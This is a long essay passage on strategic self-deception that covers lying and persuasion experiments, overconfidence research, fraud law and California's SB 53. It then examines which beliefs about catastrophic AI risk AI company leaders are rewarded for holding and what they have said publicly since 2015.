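In another experiment, 276 students chose whether to record a true video or a false one. Some were paid only if a viewer believed them, while others were paid either way. The pay was $10 for a true video and either $10 or $20 for a false one.

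| Condition for payment | Lied when both paid $10 | Lied when a lie paid $20 |
|---|---|---|
| A viewer has to believe the video | 6% | 33% |
| None | 10% | 82% |

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia take the gap between 33 and 82 per cent as a sign that many people stay honest because they think honesty is more persuasive. That may be part of the reason, but the two groups also faced very different rewards. With guaranteed payment, a lie earned an extra $10. For those who had to be believed, the students' average expectations from the earlier experiment imply these earnings:

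lie: 0.51 × $20 = $10.20

truth: 0.67 × $10 = $6.70

By the speakers' own estimates, lying was worth only $3.50 more than telling the truth. Had they known how often viewers believed each kind of video, it would have been worth $4.80 more ($10.40 for lying against $5.60 for the truth). Most of the drop from $10 to $3.50 therefore came from the ordinary risk that viewers would not believe them, and only $1.30 came from overestimating how well the truth would persuade compared with a lie. Expectations alone can't explain the speakers' choices, because lying still paid more on average. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's calculations also include a moderate dislike of lying and of risk.

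The actual advantage of the truth was about four points, which weakens Trivers's argument because it gives people little reason to deceive themselves. The expected advantage was sixteen points, which supports the argument by giving them a stronger reason.

### Whether the mistake could lead to self-deception

If people respond to the benefit they expect, an imaginary advantage might be enough to make them deceive themselves. The founder with $1 million at stake would lose only $75,000 from her false belief, because others bear most of the loss. If she expected sincerity to give her an advantage of sixteen percentage points, it would seem worth $160,000 to her, leaving aside any penalty for lying. If the real advantage were four points, it would be worth only $40,000, which is less than the false belief costs her.

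People's belief that sincerity persuades better than lying could help explain why they deceive themselves now. A founder who thinks she is a terrible liar has a stronger reason to want her battery to be safe, and this wish may bias how she reads the test report without her planning it. The belief could not explain why self-deception evolved, because natural selection depends on what works, not on what people expect to work.

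But she could also respond by telling the truth, as most of Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's students did. They had a real news story, and telling it paid reasonably well. Self-deception is more tempting when the honest pitch would lose the deal, and nobody in that experiment was in that position. The nearest evidence comes from Munich, where people who expected private confidence to sway employers gained more of it before their interviews. That finding is suggestive, so the idea remains a reasonable guess.

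Self-deceivers could even be less persuasive than liars if they overestimate how easily others recognize the truth. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia suggest that people who expect to be believed may do too little to make their case credible. A liar knows she has to prepare, but a founder who sincerely thinks her battery is safe might assume that investors will see this too, and not bring the supporting data.

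### Students who overrated themselves

The most quoted evidence from outside the laboratory is about how students judge each other. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, studied 73 first-year students in small tutorial groups at two London universities. At the end of the first tutorial, the students privately predicted the grade and rank that they and each of their classmates would get on the next assignment, earning £1 for each exactly correct prediction. Almost none knew anyone in their group before arriving at university three weeks earlier.

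Lamba and Nityananda measured self-deception as a student's own predicted grade minus the actual grade, and deception as the classmates' median prediction minus the same actual grade. A student who got an unexpectedly bad mark would therefore score high on both measures, even if nobody had influenced anybody. To avoid this, they held the actual grade constant when calculating the correlation between the two measures. It was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. About six weeks later the figures were 0.40 and 0.47, so longer acquaintance had not weakened the relationship.

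Among students who got the same grade, those who thought more highly of themselves also impressed their classmates more. This could be because confidence persuades, but it could also be because the students and their classmates were judging by the same evidence. If a student makes three good points in a tutorial, both the student and the classmates who heard them have reason to expect that student to get a good grade. If the student's essay then goes badly, the student counts as self-deceived and the classmates as deceived, even though they all made a sensible guess.

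The results for grades make this explanation more plausible. In the first round, neither the students' predictions for themselves nor their classmates' predictions for them were related to the grades they got. After one tutorial, the next grade was apparently almost unpredictable, so a wrong prediction is poor evidence of self-deception. Classmates' opinions may also have influenced the students' predictions for themselves. Lamba and Nityananda point out that the students never saw their classmates' predictions, but a student can tell from nods and follow-up questions that a comment has gone down well.

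A correlation cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The Munich experiment is much better evidence that confidence influences an audience, because the random ball made some contestants more confident by luck alone.

But neither study compared believers with liars. Wright and colleagues note that the London students were not lying. In their own experiment, they used a questionnaire to measure speakers' general tendency to deceive themselves. Speakers with high scores were less credible whether they were lying or telling the truth, and less confident when they lied. Wright and colleagues treat this as evidence against Trivers's theory.

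The result is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. The tablet told speakers when to lie, so they knew they were saying something false, while the hypothesis concerns people who don't know. Someone who lies badly might even have more to gain from self-deception. The result does suggest that being prone to self-deception doesn't make someone a convincing speaker in general, though it comes from only 75 people and is one of many correlations the researchers examined.

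### Whether self-deception saves effort

Lying could put speakers at a disadvantage even if listeners miss the cues. A liar has to keep the true story in mind while telling a false one, which leaves less attention for the audience. The speakers in Wright and colleagues' experiment said that lying took more effort than telling the truth, and a self-deceiver should not have to make that extra effort.

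Jian, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, tried to measure how much mental effort self-deception saves. Students took a short general-knowledge test and then a longer one. One group could see the answers to the first test, and then predicted their scores on the second, which had no answers. People in this position tend to overestimate their scores, as though they had known the answers all along, and the researchers treated this as self-deception. A second group also saw answers, but marked their own second test after hearing that nobody would check, which gave them a chance to cheat. A control group saw no answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, the group with a chance to cheat rated their mental load at 62, the self-deception group at 34 and the control group at 29.

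The difference is large, but only the second group had to mark and add up their own scores, which takes effort even for an honest person. None of the self-deceivers had to persuade anyone that a falsehood was true. The students also rated their own load. In a second experiment, students prepared to hide certain words from either a teacher or a fellow student. Those who expected to deceive the teacher reported the lower load, 34 compared with 58, but the article at one point draws the opposite conclusion from these figures. A fairer test would have two groups make the same false pitch, one believing it and one not, and measure how well each answered unexpected questions.

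Sincerity may also spare people the guilt of deceiving others, which McKay and colleagues criticise von Hippel and Trivers for ignoring. A founder who hates lying might gain more from a clear conscience than from sounding more convincing. That benefit would be private, however, and would give her a reason to deceive herself even if investors would believe her lies.

### Felt and displayed confidence

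Good evidence supports von Hippel and Trivers's broader claim that overconfidence brings social gains. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies, and in three of them overconfident people gained higher status in their groups. This held in both short-lived and longer-lasting groups, and the studies included experiments and observation. The pattern was less consistent among the Australian schoolboys.

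An audience responds to the confidence it can see, though, and people can display more than they feel. Van Zant (2021) found that advisers overclaimed even when the people they advised punished them for it, and attributed this to deliberate self-promotion, not self-deception. Most of the Munich contestants exaggerated to employers too. If feigned confidence is as convincing as real belief, a founder can benefit from looking confident and still judge her battery accurately.

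Private confidence still seemed to help the Munich contestants beyond the effect of what they said, so faking confidence may not work quite as well as feeling it. The advantage of real belief may depend on how well the speaker can act, since self-deception adds little for someone who can fake confidence well.

People can also avoid conscious lying without adopting a false belief. Dunning (2011), in *Get thee to a laboratory*, proposes that people deceive others better by not caring what is true. The bluffing founder who has never opened her engineers' report has no guilty knowledge to hide, so she should show as few cues as a self-deceiver. She may still ship dangerous packs, but she has not convinced herself that they are safe, so she has less to unlearn if a customer reports a fire. Experiments that compare only liars with believers cannot show whether belief itself helps or whether it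 is enough not to know that one is wrong.

### When others find out

People can be exposed as overconfident without losing much status, at least when they have overrated their ability at a task and nobody has suffered much for it. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* points out that people in the 2012 studies were unlikely to discover how able anyone really was. In its own experiments, groups learned their members' true abilities and did not turn against those who had been overconfident. These results do not show that investors would be as forgiving after a serious loss, such as a warehouse fire.

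Trivers's argument also assumes that audiences forgive a sincere error more readily than a lie. None of the experiments above tests this directly. To do so, researchers would have to give people the same false pitch with the same consequences, tell some that the speaker had believed it and others that she had not, and compare the penalties each group chose.

People who would forgive a sincere error must first recognise it as one. Suppose the founder's claim turns out to be false and investors judge from her manner alone whether she had believed it. At the rates Bond and DePaulo report, they would accept a sincere founder's excuse 61 per cent of the time and a liar's 53 per cent. Sincerity would then spare her only 8 per cent of the extra penalty for lying. The earlier example valued this protection at $50,000 because it assumed that investors could always recognise a lie once the facts came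 out. If they have to guess from her manner, it is worth only $4,000.

If sincere belief also gave her an eight-point advantage in the pitch, it would gain her $84,000 in total, slightly more than the $75,000 it costs her when others bear most of the damage. With Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's four-point advantage, the total gain would be only $42,000, and she would do better to lie. So whether self-deception is profitable can depend on small differences in how well people detect lies.

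Investors who have lost money are unlikely to rely on her manner and will ask for the test report, her messages to the engineers and the date of the last test. These records can show that a liar knew about the fires, so they make sincerity more valuable to a founder who had no warning. They help a founder much less if she read the report and talked herself out of believing it, because her records may look just like a liar's.

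## What sincere belief gains from investors, recruits and regulators

How much a founder gains by believing her own pitch depends on who is listening. Sincerity helps most with people who cannot check her claims and so judge her by her manner, and who treat a lie far more harshly than a mistake. It also helps more if they meet her often, because a liar has to keep her story straight every time.

### Investors and the one-minute pitch

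An investor hearing a first pitch can check very little, because the product may not exist yet and the sales forecasts are about future years. Investors learn much more after they invest, since venture capital funds usually see the accounts and often take a seat on the board. If they catch a founder lying, they can refuse her more money, remove her or sue. They can be more forgiving of honest failure, because most start-ups fail and investors rely on a few large successes to cover the losses.

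Delivery matters in a first pitch. Hu and Ma (2025), in *Persuading Investors*, collected 1,139 videos that start-ups had recorded for applications to five large American accelerators, programmes that give young companies a small investment and some training. Half the videos lasted 68 seconds or less. Software rated the speakers' facial expressions ten times a second and scored their tone of voice and choice of words. Hu and Ma combined the scores into a measure of how positive, warm and passionate each pitch was.

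The accelerators funded about 8.5 per cent of applicants. A pitch that was one standard deviation more positive was about three percentage points more likely to win funding. Of the most positive fifth of pitches, 12.3 per cent won funding, compared with 6.1 per cent of the least positive fifth. Controlling for the founders' education and work experience barely changed the estimates. Founders who talked more about their own ability did worse, which is odd if investors want able founders.

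Yet among the start-ups that won funding, those with more positive pitches later hired fewer people, attracted less venture capital and were more likely to close. Hu and Ma think this is because investors set a lower bar for enthusiastic founders. Suppose an accelerator backs every company it scores at 80 or more, and unwittingly adds ten points for an enthusiastic pitch. An enthusiastic founder can then get in with a company that deserves only 70, while other founders need one that deserves 80. Among the companies it backs, those with enthusiastic founders will do worse on average, even though the enthusiasm did them no harm.

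The researchers also had 102 master's students at Yale watch ten pitches each, decide which companies to back, and estimate each company's chance of survival. The students earned course credit for good investments and accurate estimates. A pitch delivered one standard deviation more positively raised their survival estimate by two percentage points, from an average of 31 per cent. Among real start-ups that had won funding, the same increase in positivity was associated with a chance of survival almost 12 points lower.

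Hu and Ma's working paper attributes 82 per cent of the resulting bias to false beliefs about the companies, and the rest to a simple liking for positive people. That figure compares the students with an investor who knew that positive founders' companies would do worse. It does not measure how far the warm delivery itself changed the students' minds. The paper's own estimates allow a rough calculation of that, by multiplying the two-point rise in belief by the weight that students gave to their beliefs when they invested:

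effect through belief: 0.020 × 2.208 ≈ 0.044

effect through liking: 0.067

By this estimate, changed beliefs explain only about 40 per cent of the effect of a positive pitch. Some investors may back a founder because they enjoy her company, without becoming more convinced that her product works. The students also saw real pitches, and the warmer ones may have had more attractive ideas, so even the total effect is uncertain.

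None of this evidence shows that investors reward sincerity. Hu and Ma measured the founders' enthusiasm, but nobody asked the founders what they privately believed. The software would have given a high score to a founder who smiled throughout a pitch for a product she doubted. Lying is also unusually easy in a recorded pitch, because founders can film it again until it looks right and don't have to answer questions. Sincere belief may still make enthusiasm easier to produce.

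A less positive delivery also reduced the chance of funding about nine times as much for all-women teams as for teams of men. If people come to believe what it benefits them to believe, women who pitch without men would have an especially strong reason to talk themselves into enthusiasm. Testing this prediction could distinguish strategic self-deception from general optimism among founders, but it would require measuring their private beliefs.

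### Employees, suppliers and the chief executive's own money

A job candidate can read about a company's products and funding but usually can't see its internal test results. After joining, she may work beside the people who ran the tests, and she will hear the chief executive speak many times in front of colleagues who know which claims are true. If she concludes that the chief executive is lying, she can leave, warn her friends or report the company. A chief executive who doesn't believe the story therefore has to keep it up for years in front of well-informed employees.

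Employees and suppliers seem to commit themselves more to companies whose chief executives are very confident. Phua, Tham and Wei (2018), in *Are overconfident CEOs better leaders?*, identified such executives from their stock options, which let the holder buy company shares at a fixed price. An executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so once the options can be used and the share price is well above the fixed price, the cautious choice is to take the profit and invest it elsewhere. The researchers classed executives as overconfident once they had at least twice kept options when the shares were worth 67 per cent more than the fixed price.

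*Can Being Overconfident Make You a Better Leader?* (Phua, Tham and Wei, 2018) summarizes research on 1,921 American companies between 1993 and 2011. Fewer employees left the companies with overconfident executives, it reports, and employees there kept a larger share of their retirement savings in company stock. These people had already joined, so the results concern how long recruits stay and how much they invest in the company, not whether the chief executive persuaded them to join.

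In a 2016 draft, Phua and colleagues studied suppliers that earned at least a tenth of their revenue from one customer. In an average year, 7.2 per cent of companies gained such a supplier, and having an overconfident chief executive raised the chance by 1.2 percentage points. After allowing for other differences between companies, suppliers' relationships with these chief executives' companies were also about 20 per cent less likely to end at any given time. Their suppliers spent more on research and development, especially when they were small compared with the customer and had most to lose if the customer dropped them.

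The draft also tested whether suppliers respond to what executives do or to how confident they appear in the press. Executives' holding on to options predicted that a company would gain suppliers, but confident press coverage did not reliably predict this. Phua and colleagues conclude that suppliers respond to actions rather than words. This was a somewhat weak test of words, because the press measure only recorded whether more articles linked the executive with confidence than with a lack of it. A supplier's impression from a long meeting might matter much more.

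Still, the result suggests that belief can persuade regardless of how the speaker sounds, because a believer will accept risks that a liar would rather avoid. Suppose an investor asks the battery founder to give up $200,000 of salary in return for shares that will be worth $500,000 if her packs prove safe and nothing if they do not. If she sees a 70 per cent chance that they are safe, she expects the shares to be worth $350,000, so she accepts. A liar who puts the chance at 20 per cent expects them to be worth only $100,000, and so would expect to lose $100,000 by accepting.

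The liar might still accept, because the stake is worth losing if it raises her chance of closing a $1 million round by more than ten percentage points. A personal stake therefore identifies a liar only when it is large compared with what she hopes to gain by lying. It also makes self-deception more expensive, because a founder who is wrong about the batteries loses her own money as well as the investors'.

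Another difficulty with this research is that some of these executives may have been right. Among companies with at least one dependent supplier, those with supposedly overconfident executives earned share returns 0.38 per cent a month higher than standard measures of risk would predict. The others earned 0.12 per cent more than predicted, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An executive who keeps shares in a company that goes on to do well has not obviously misjudged it. Suppliers and employees may also have been attracted by the company's success rather than by the executive's faith in it.

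Phua and colleagues tried to address this by looking at executives who had bought their own company's shares shortly before the shares did badly. These executives evidently lacked good inside information, and the results for suppliers were similar. That makes it more likely that mistaken confidence can attract commitment, but it does not show why the executives were confident. They might have talked themselves into it because they had suppliers to win over, or they might have been confident since they were young.

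If they were wrong, their employees could suffer more than they did. An employee who keeps her retirement savings in company shares can lose her job and her savings at once.

### Regulators and the memory experiments

Regulators, unlike investors and recruits, can order a company to hand over documents, question its staff under oath and compare today's statements with those of five years ago. In September 2026, for example, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a legal demand for information as part of an investigation into incidents involving the company's AI models. A regulator who catches a lie can seek fines or a prosecution, and may distrust the company for years.

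These powers make appearing honest less important, but many regulators use them only after something has gone wrong. Before that, they often depend on the company's own account of the risks, since the company built the product and chose the tests. A chief executive who has sincerely dismissed a warning will not mention it, and the regulator may not know there is anything to ask for.

Direct evidence on regulators is missing. The closest experiments are in Lu and Chang's *Deceiving Yourself to Better Deceive High-Status Compared to Equal-Status Others* (2014), which studied students deceiving people of higher or equal status. Lu and Chang reasoned that lying to high-status people is more dangerous, so self-deception should be more common in front of them. If so, the mind might make the truth temporarily inaccessible and recover it after the deception.

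Students studied material they would later have to conceal, and took one memory test before the deception ended and another afterwards. Those deceiving someone of higher status remembered less on the first test than on the second. Lu and Chang took this as a sign that these students had hidden the information from themselves for as long as they needed to hide it from the other person.

Jian and colleagues used a similar design in their experiment on hiding words from a teacher or a fellow student. The 100 students, including comparison groups with nothing to hide, studied 60 two-character words. After a five-minute distraction, they saw the first characters of some of the words and had to supply the second characters. The researchers distinguished words that students recalled deliberately from words that came to mind without effort, and expected deception to interfere only with effortless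 recall. They again found poorer recall among students preparing to deceive a teacher.

There are simpler explanations for this forgetting. Lying to a teacher is more frightening than lying to a classmate, and nervous people often remember badly. Students who know they must not mention a word may also try not to think about it. An improvement on a second test may be partly due to practice or relief. Jian and colleagues also had only 25 students in each of their four groups, so the results need repeating with more students.

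Even if the students did hide the words from themselves, forgetting a word is different from coming to believe something false. A founder who deceives herself about a battery usually remembers the fires and explains them away. The experiments also don't show whether poorer memory makes anyone more convincing, which is what would matter to her.

It is also unclear whether a teacher can stand in for a regulator. *The Influence of Self-Control and Social Status on Self-Deception* (2018) reports that students who felt low in status overestimated their future test scores more than students who felt high in status. That fits the idea that self-deception is for dealing with superiors, but the head of a large company may not feel inferior to the official who inspects it. *People are less likely to selfishly deceive those who achieved status through virtue than through dominance or competence* (2025)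 reports that the source of status matters too. A regulator's power to punish is closer to dominance, whereas students may respect a teacher for knowledge or character.

### When the law excuses a sincere mistake

The law can give a speaker a much stronger reason to be sincere than a slightly more convincing manner does. The law affects the trade-off formula through the extra penalty for a knowing lie, which can be the difference between prison and no punishment. But sincerity does not protect everyone. The table shows how American law treats a speaker who honestly believed a false statement without good reason.

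| Legal rule | Does her belief protect her? |
|---|---|
| Criminal wire fraud | Yes, if she believed the statement itself |
| Rule 10b-5, the main rule against securities fraud | Yes, unless she was reckless |
| Civil action by the securities regulator for negligence | No |
| Opinion in a document for a public share offering | Only if she has not left out facts that make the opinion misleading |
| Forecast by a public company, when investors sue | Yes |
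| California's SB 53, on catastrophic risk from AI | No |

Rule 10b-5 applies to private start-ups as well as public companies. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court held that investors who sue under it must show an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so carelessness is not enough. Lower courts also accept recklessness, generally meaning that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it.

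The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, does not always have to prove that much. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court confirmed that the SEC can bring some civil cases over the sale of securities for negligence. A founder who sincerely but carelessly told investors that her packs were safe might therefore lose a case brought by the SEC even if she defeated the investors' own lawsuit.

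### Opinions and forecasts

Speakers often protect themselves by saying "we believe". The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful in the documents for a share offering. The federal government later accused it of taking illegal payments from drug manufacturers. Investors sued under a law that can make a company liable for false statements in such documents even if it made them innocently.

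The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can mislead investors about the reasons behind it. When a company says it believes its conduct is lawful, a reasonable investor will assume it has looked into the matter. The investor may have a claim if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if it ignored its lawyers' advice and kept quiet about it. The company doesn't have to mention every doubt, such as the disagreement of a single junior lawyer.

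Suppose the battery founder takes her company public and writes that she believes the packs are safe. If she has talked herself into this, she hasn't lied about her belief. But investors will assume that the tests support it, and she has left out an engineers' report that says the opposite, so she can still be accused of hiding how weak the evidence was.

The law is more lenient about forecasts. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors who sue a public company over a forecast generally have to prove that the speaker knew it was false or misleading, so even an absurdly hopeful forecast is protected if the speaker believed it. The Act also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, and many courts apply that protection regardless of what the speaker believed.

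This safe harbour does not cover private companies, initial public offerings, cases that the regulator brings, or claims about the present. For example, it can cover a public company's forecast that its next battery will be safe, but not its claim that its current battery has passed every test.

### Deliberate ignorance

Rules that excuse sincere belief could encourage people to avoid bad news. Courts limit this with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats some people who avoided learning a fact as though they had known it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case in which a Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

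Under the Court's test, a person must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. A founder who thinks her packs are probably dangerous and orders the engineers not to test them meets both requirements, while one who never suspected a problem meets neither.

A self-deceiver may not count as wilfully blind, although a court might still call her reckless. On the fuller version of Alfred Mele's account, she consciously thinks there is a significant chance that she is wrong, but that may be well short of the high probability that wilful blindness requires. The doctrine also requires a deliberate effort to stay ignorant, and she may have stopped testing simply because one good result satisfied her. The more thoroughly she has convinced herself, the better her defence against a finding of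 wilful blindness, which is uncomfortable if she did it by treating the evidence badly.

In practice, she also has to persuade a court that she believed what she said, and her records may look just like a liar's. Although an unreasonable belief can be a complete defence in law, the defence may still fail because the court doesn't accept that she held the belief.

### Elizabeth Holmes's defence

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos, a company that said it could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. Federal prosecutors accused her of defrauding investors and patients. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, so a person who honestly believes what she says does not commit it. Good faith was therefore a valid defence in principle, but it failed at Holmes's trial.

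At the trial in 2021, Holmes's lawyers argued that she had believed in the technology and that failing in business is not a crime. She testified about encouraging reports on the technology, but also acknowledged that she had added drug companies' logos to reports that investors received. In January 2022, the jury convicted her on four counts concerning investors, acquitted her on four concerning patients, and could not agree on three more concerning investors. The judge sentenced her to eleven years and three months in prison, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in February 2025.

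On the four counts, the jury found beyond reasonable doubt that Holmes intended to defraud. It did not have to decide whether she expected the technology to work one day. In federal courts in California, an honest belief that a statement is true can defeat a fraud charge, but a belief that everything will turn out well and investors will eventually get their money back cannot.

Many founders could fail to notice that distinction. Suppose the battery founder is sure that her engineers will solve the problem within a year, so she tells investors that the current packs have passed a test they failed. She may be sincere about the future, and even right, but she has still lied about the test. Self-deception helps her under fraud law only if it extends to the particular facts she states.

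### California's rule on catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they must not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks.

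The law makes an exception for statements "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions. Suppose a company says that its model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, and this proves false. If the company tested the model carefully and had good grounds for the claim, the exception should apply. It plainly does not apply if the company's managers knew the claim was false. It also does not apply if they sincerely dismissed strong contrary evidence from their own testers, because their belief was honest but unreasonable.

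Under SB 53, therefore, self-deception can't replace good evidence. The company also legally makes the statement, so its chief executive's ignorance may not help it much. A court could ask whether the company's claim was reasonable when its own staff had contrary results, even if nobody had reported them to senior management.

According to an analysis by the California Assembly, late amendments added the exception and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty section, which had not changed by May 2026, applies to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company might reasonably worry more about the publicity, or about investors using the same facts in a lawsuit.

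The state also needs a way to find out that a statement was false. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, noted that it would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that such a report must give the date of the incident, a short, plain description, and the reasons why it qualifies. The developer writes the report, so managers who have convinced themselves that an incident was harmless may see no need to send one.

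Employees can correct some of this. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects employees who report that a large developer has made materially false or misleading statements about its safety framework. If managers dismiss a tester's warning, the tester can take it to the authorities, who may judge it differently. However, late amendments removed contractors from these protections, and companies may use contractors for some testing.

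State of mind may matter in other cases against AI companies too. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (November 2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. A company could know that safeguards were missing without believing that they were necessary.

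The hardest question under SB 53 will often be what counts as reasonable. A court can compare a claim about a past test with the test results. Judging a statement that a future model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe will be much harder, because experts disagree widely and there are no similar past events from which to calculate the odds. A developer could hold a very optimistic view, cite respected people who share it, and stay within the exception. The rule therefore constrains sincere developers less when they predict catastrophic risk than when they make claims that can already be checked, even though mistaken predictions could do more harm.

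## Which beliefs AI leaders are rewarded for holding

For the founder with the dangerous battery, the obviously convenient belief is that her packs are safe, but several different beliefs could be convenient for the head of an AI company. If investors pay more for a technology that sounds dangerous, the strategic self-deception hypothesis predicts that leaders will come to overestimate the danger. It predicts that they will come to underestimate it only if their audiences reward a low-risk narrative, in which advanced AI is unlikely to cause catastrophe or is safe in the speaker's own hands.

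### Four convenient beliefs

The simplest belief that AI leaders may be rewarded for holding is that catastrophe is unlikely. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects examples from the heads of large technology companies. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI is "no different than how microwaves work". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. This belief is most useful with regulators. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg met Elon Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

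Saying that catastrophe is unlikely does little to set an AI company apart, and it repels researchers who want to work on preventing it. A company that needs those researchers does better with the belief that the risk is real but the company can manage it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and the company had a safety team before it had a product.

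This belief can also appeal to investors. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* calls safety central to Anthropic's brand but tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. Companies sometimes have to give up revenue to convince others that they are careful.

An AI company also has to explain why it is building something dangerous, and the third belief, that others will build the technology anyway, lets it do so. This belief eases recruits' consciences, gives investors a race to fund, and lets a company warn its government that restraint would hand the lead to China. It is less helpful with an investor who wonders what stops those rivals from taking the company's customers. The belief may also be true. If every leader holds it and builds accordingly, each is right that the others will build, and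 holding it isn't self-deception, even if it is convenient.

The fourth belief is that the technology is powerful enough to be dangerous. Investors may hear mainly that it is powerful, and regulators that it is dangerous.

| Belief | Investors | Recruits | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe is unlikely | Less fear of regulation, but no advantage over rivals | Suits people who do not worry about AI and repels those who do | A reason to leave the industry alone |
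| This company can manage the risk | A trusted brand, at some cost in revenue | Attracts people who worry about AI | A reason to trust this company |
| Others will build it anyway | A race worth funding, against rivals who may win it | Makes taking part easier to justify | A reason not to slow companies at home |
| It is powerful enough to be dangerous | Huge possible profits, but also a threat of regulation | Makes the work seem important, or wrong | A reason to step in |

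The entries are guesses about what each audience would want to hear, and people within an audience, such as politicians, differ. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for more scrutiny before ordinary savers are exposed to the risks, and David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. A warning that impresses Sanders may turn Sacks into an opponent, so the most useful belief can change with an election.

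### What leaders have said since 2015

In February 2015, nearly a year before OpenAI's formal founding, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he told a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime.

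In May 2023, Altman signed a one-sentence public statement with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and hundreds of others. The statement, quoted in Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause*, began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and placed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement is compatible with nearly all of the four beliefs. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sensibly sign it. It also contains no request to stop building AI, so a leader could sign while believing that his own company was the best hope of reducing the risk, or that rivals would carry on whatever he did. The signatures show that three heads of leading AI companies were willing to publicly connect their own technology with human extinction, which Huang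 and Zuckerberg were not doing.

Altman's other remarks from 2023 vary with the occasion. According to Capital Brief, he said on the StrictlyVC podcast that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, it can go "quite wrong". Under the heading *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* criticises his testimony for listing concerns such as privacy, disinformation and economic impacts instead of repeating his 2015 warning. That is what one would expect if regulators reward reassurance, but in the same year he also signed the extinction statement, which senators could read.

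By November 2023 Altman was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." Obsolete notes that his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* did not mention extinction and named job disruption as the only specific downside. A month later Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a pessimist.

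The warnings continued in 2025, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk. In January 2026, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* discussed dangers that included rogue AI systems and the use of AI for mass destruction. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). That range implies he thinks the catastrophe is less likely than not, but it is still far from a low-risk narrative.

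In June 2026, OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Proposed IPO Opens a Trifecta of Opportunities For Them* reports that Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay *Built to benefit everyone* the same day. They asked for an international body to coordinate the most advanced AI development and slow it down where necessary, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*. A company that expects its rivals to refuse gives up little by promising to slow down if everyone does, though it would give up a great deal if they agreed.

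Anthropic published its own prospectus that October. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the sentence that drew the most attention. In it, Anthropic reports concerns, "both within our organization" and outside it, that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop and run it without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security. This condition leaves open the possibility that a company with appropriate safeguards could avoid those risks. But Anthropic also concedes in the prospectus that its present safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them before.

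The company's structure serves as a similar argument to investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against other people's interests and a stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally appoint most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Anyone buying the shares is therefore relying heavily on the founders' judgement, so the founders benefit if investors think the risk is in good hands.

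### Whether warnings of doom are a sales pitch

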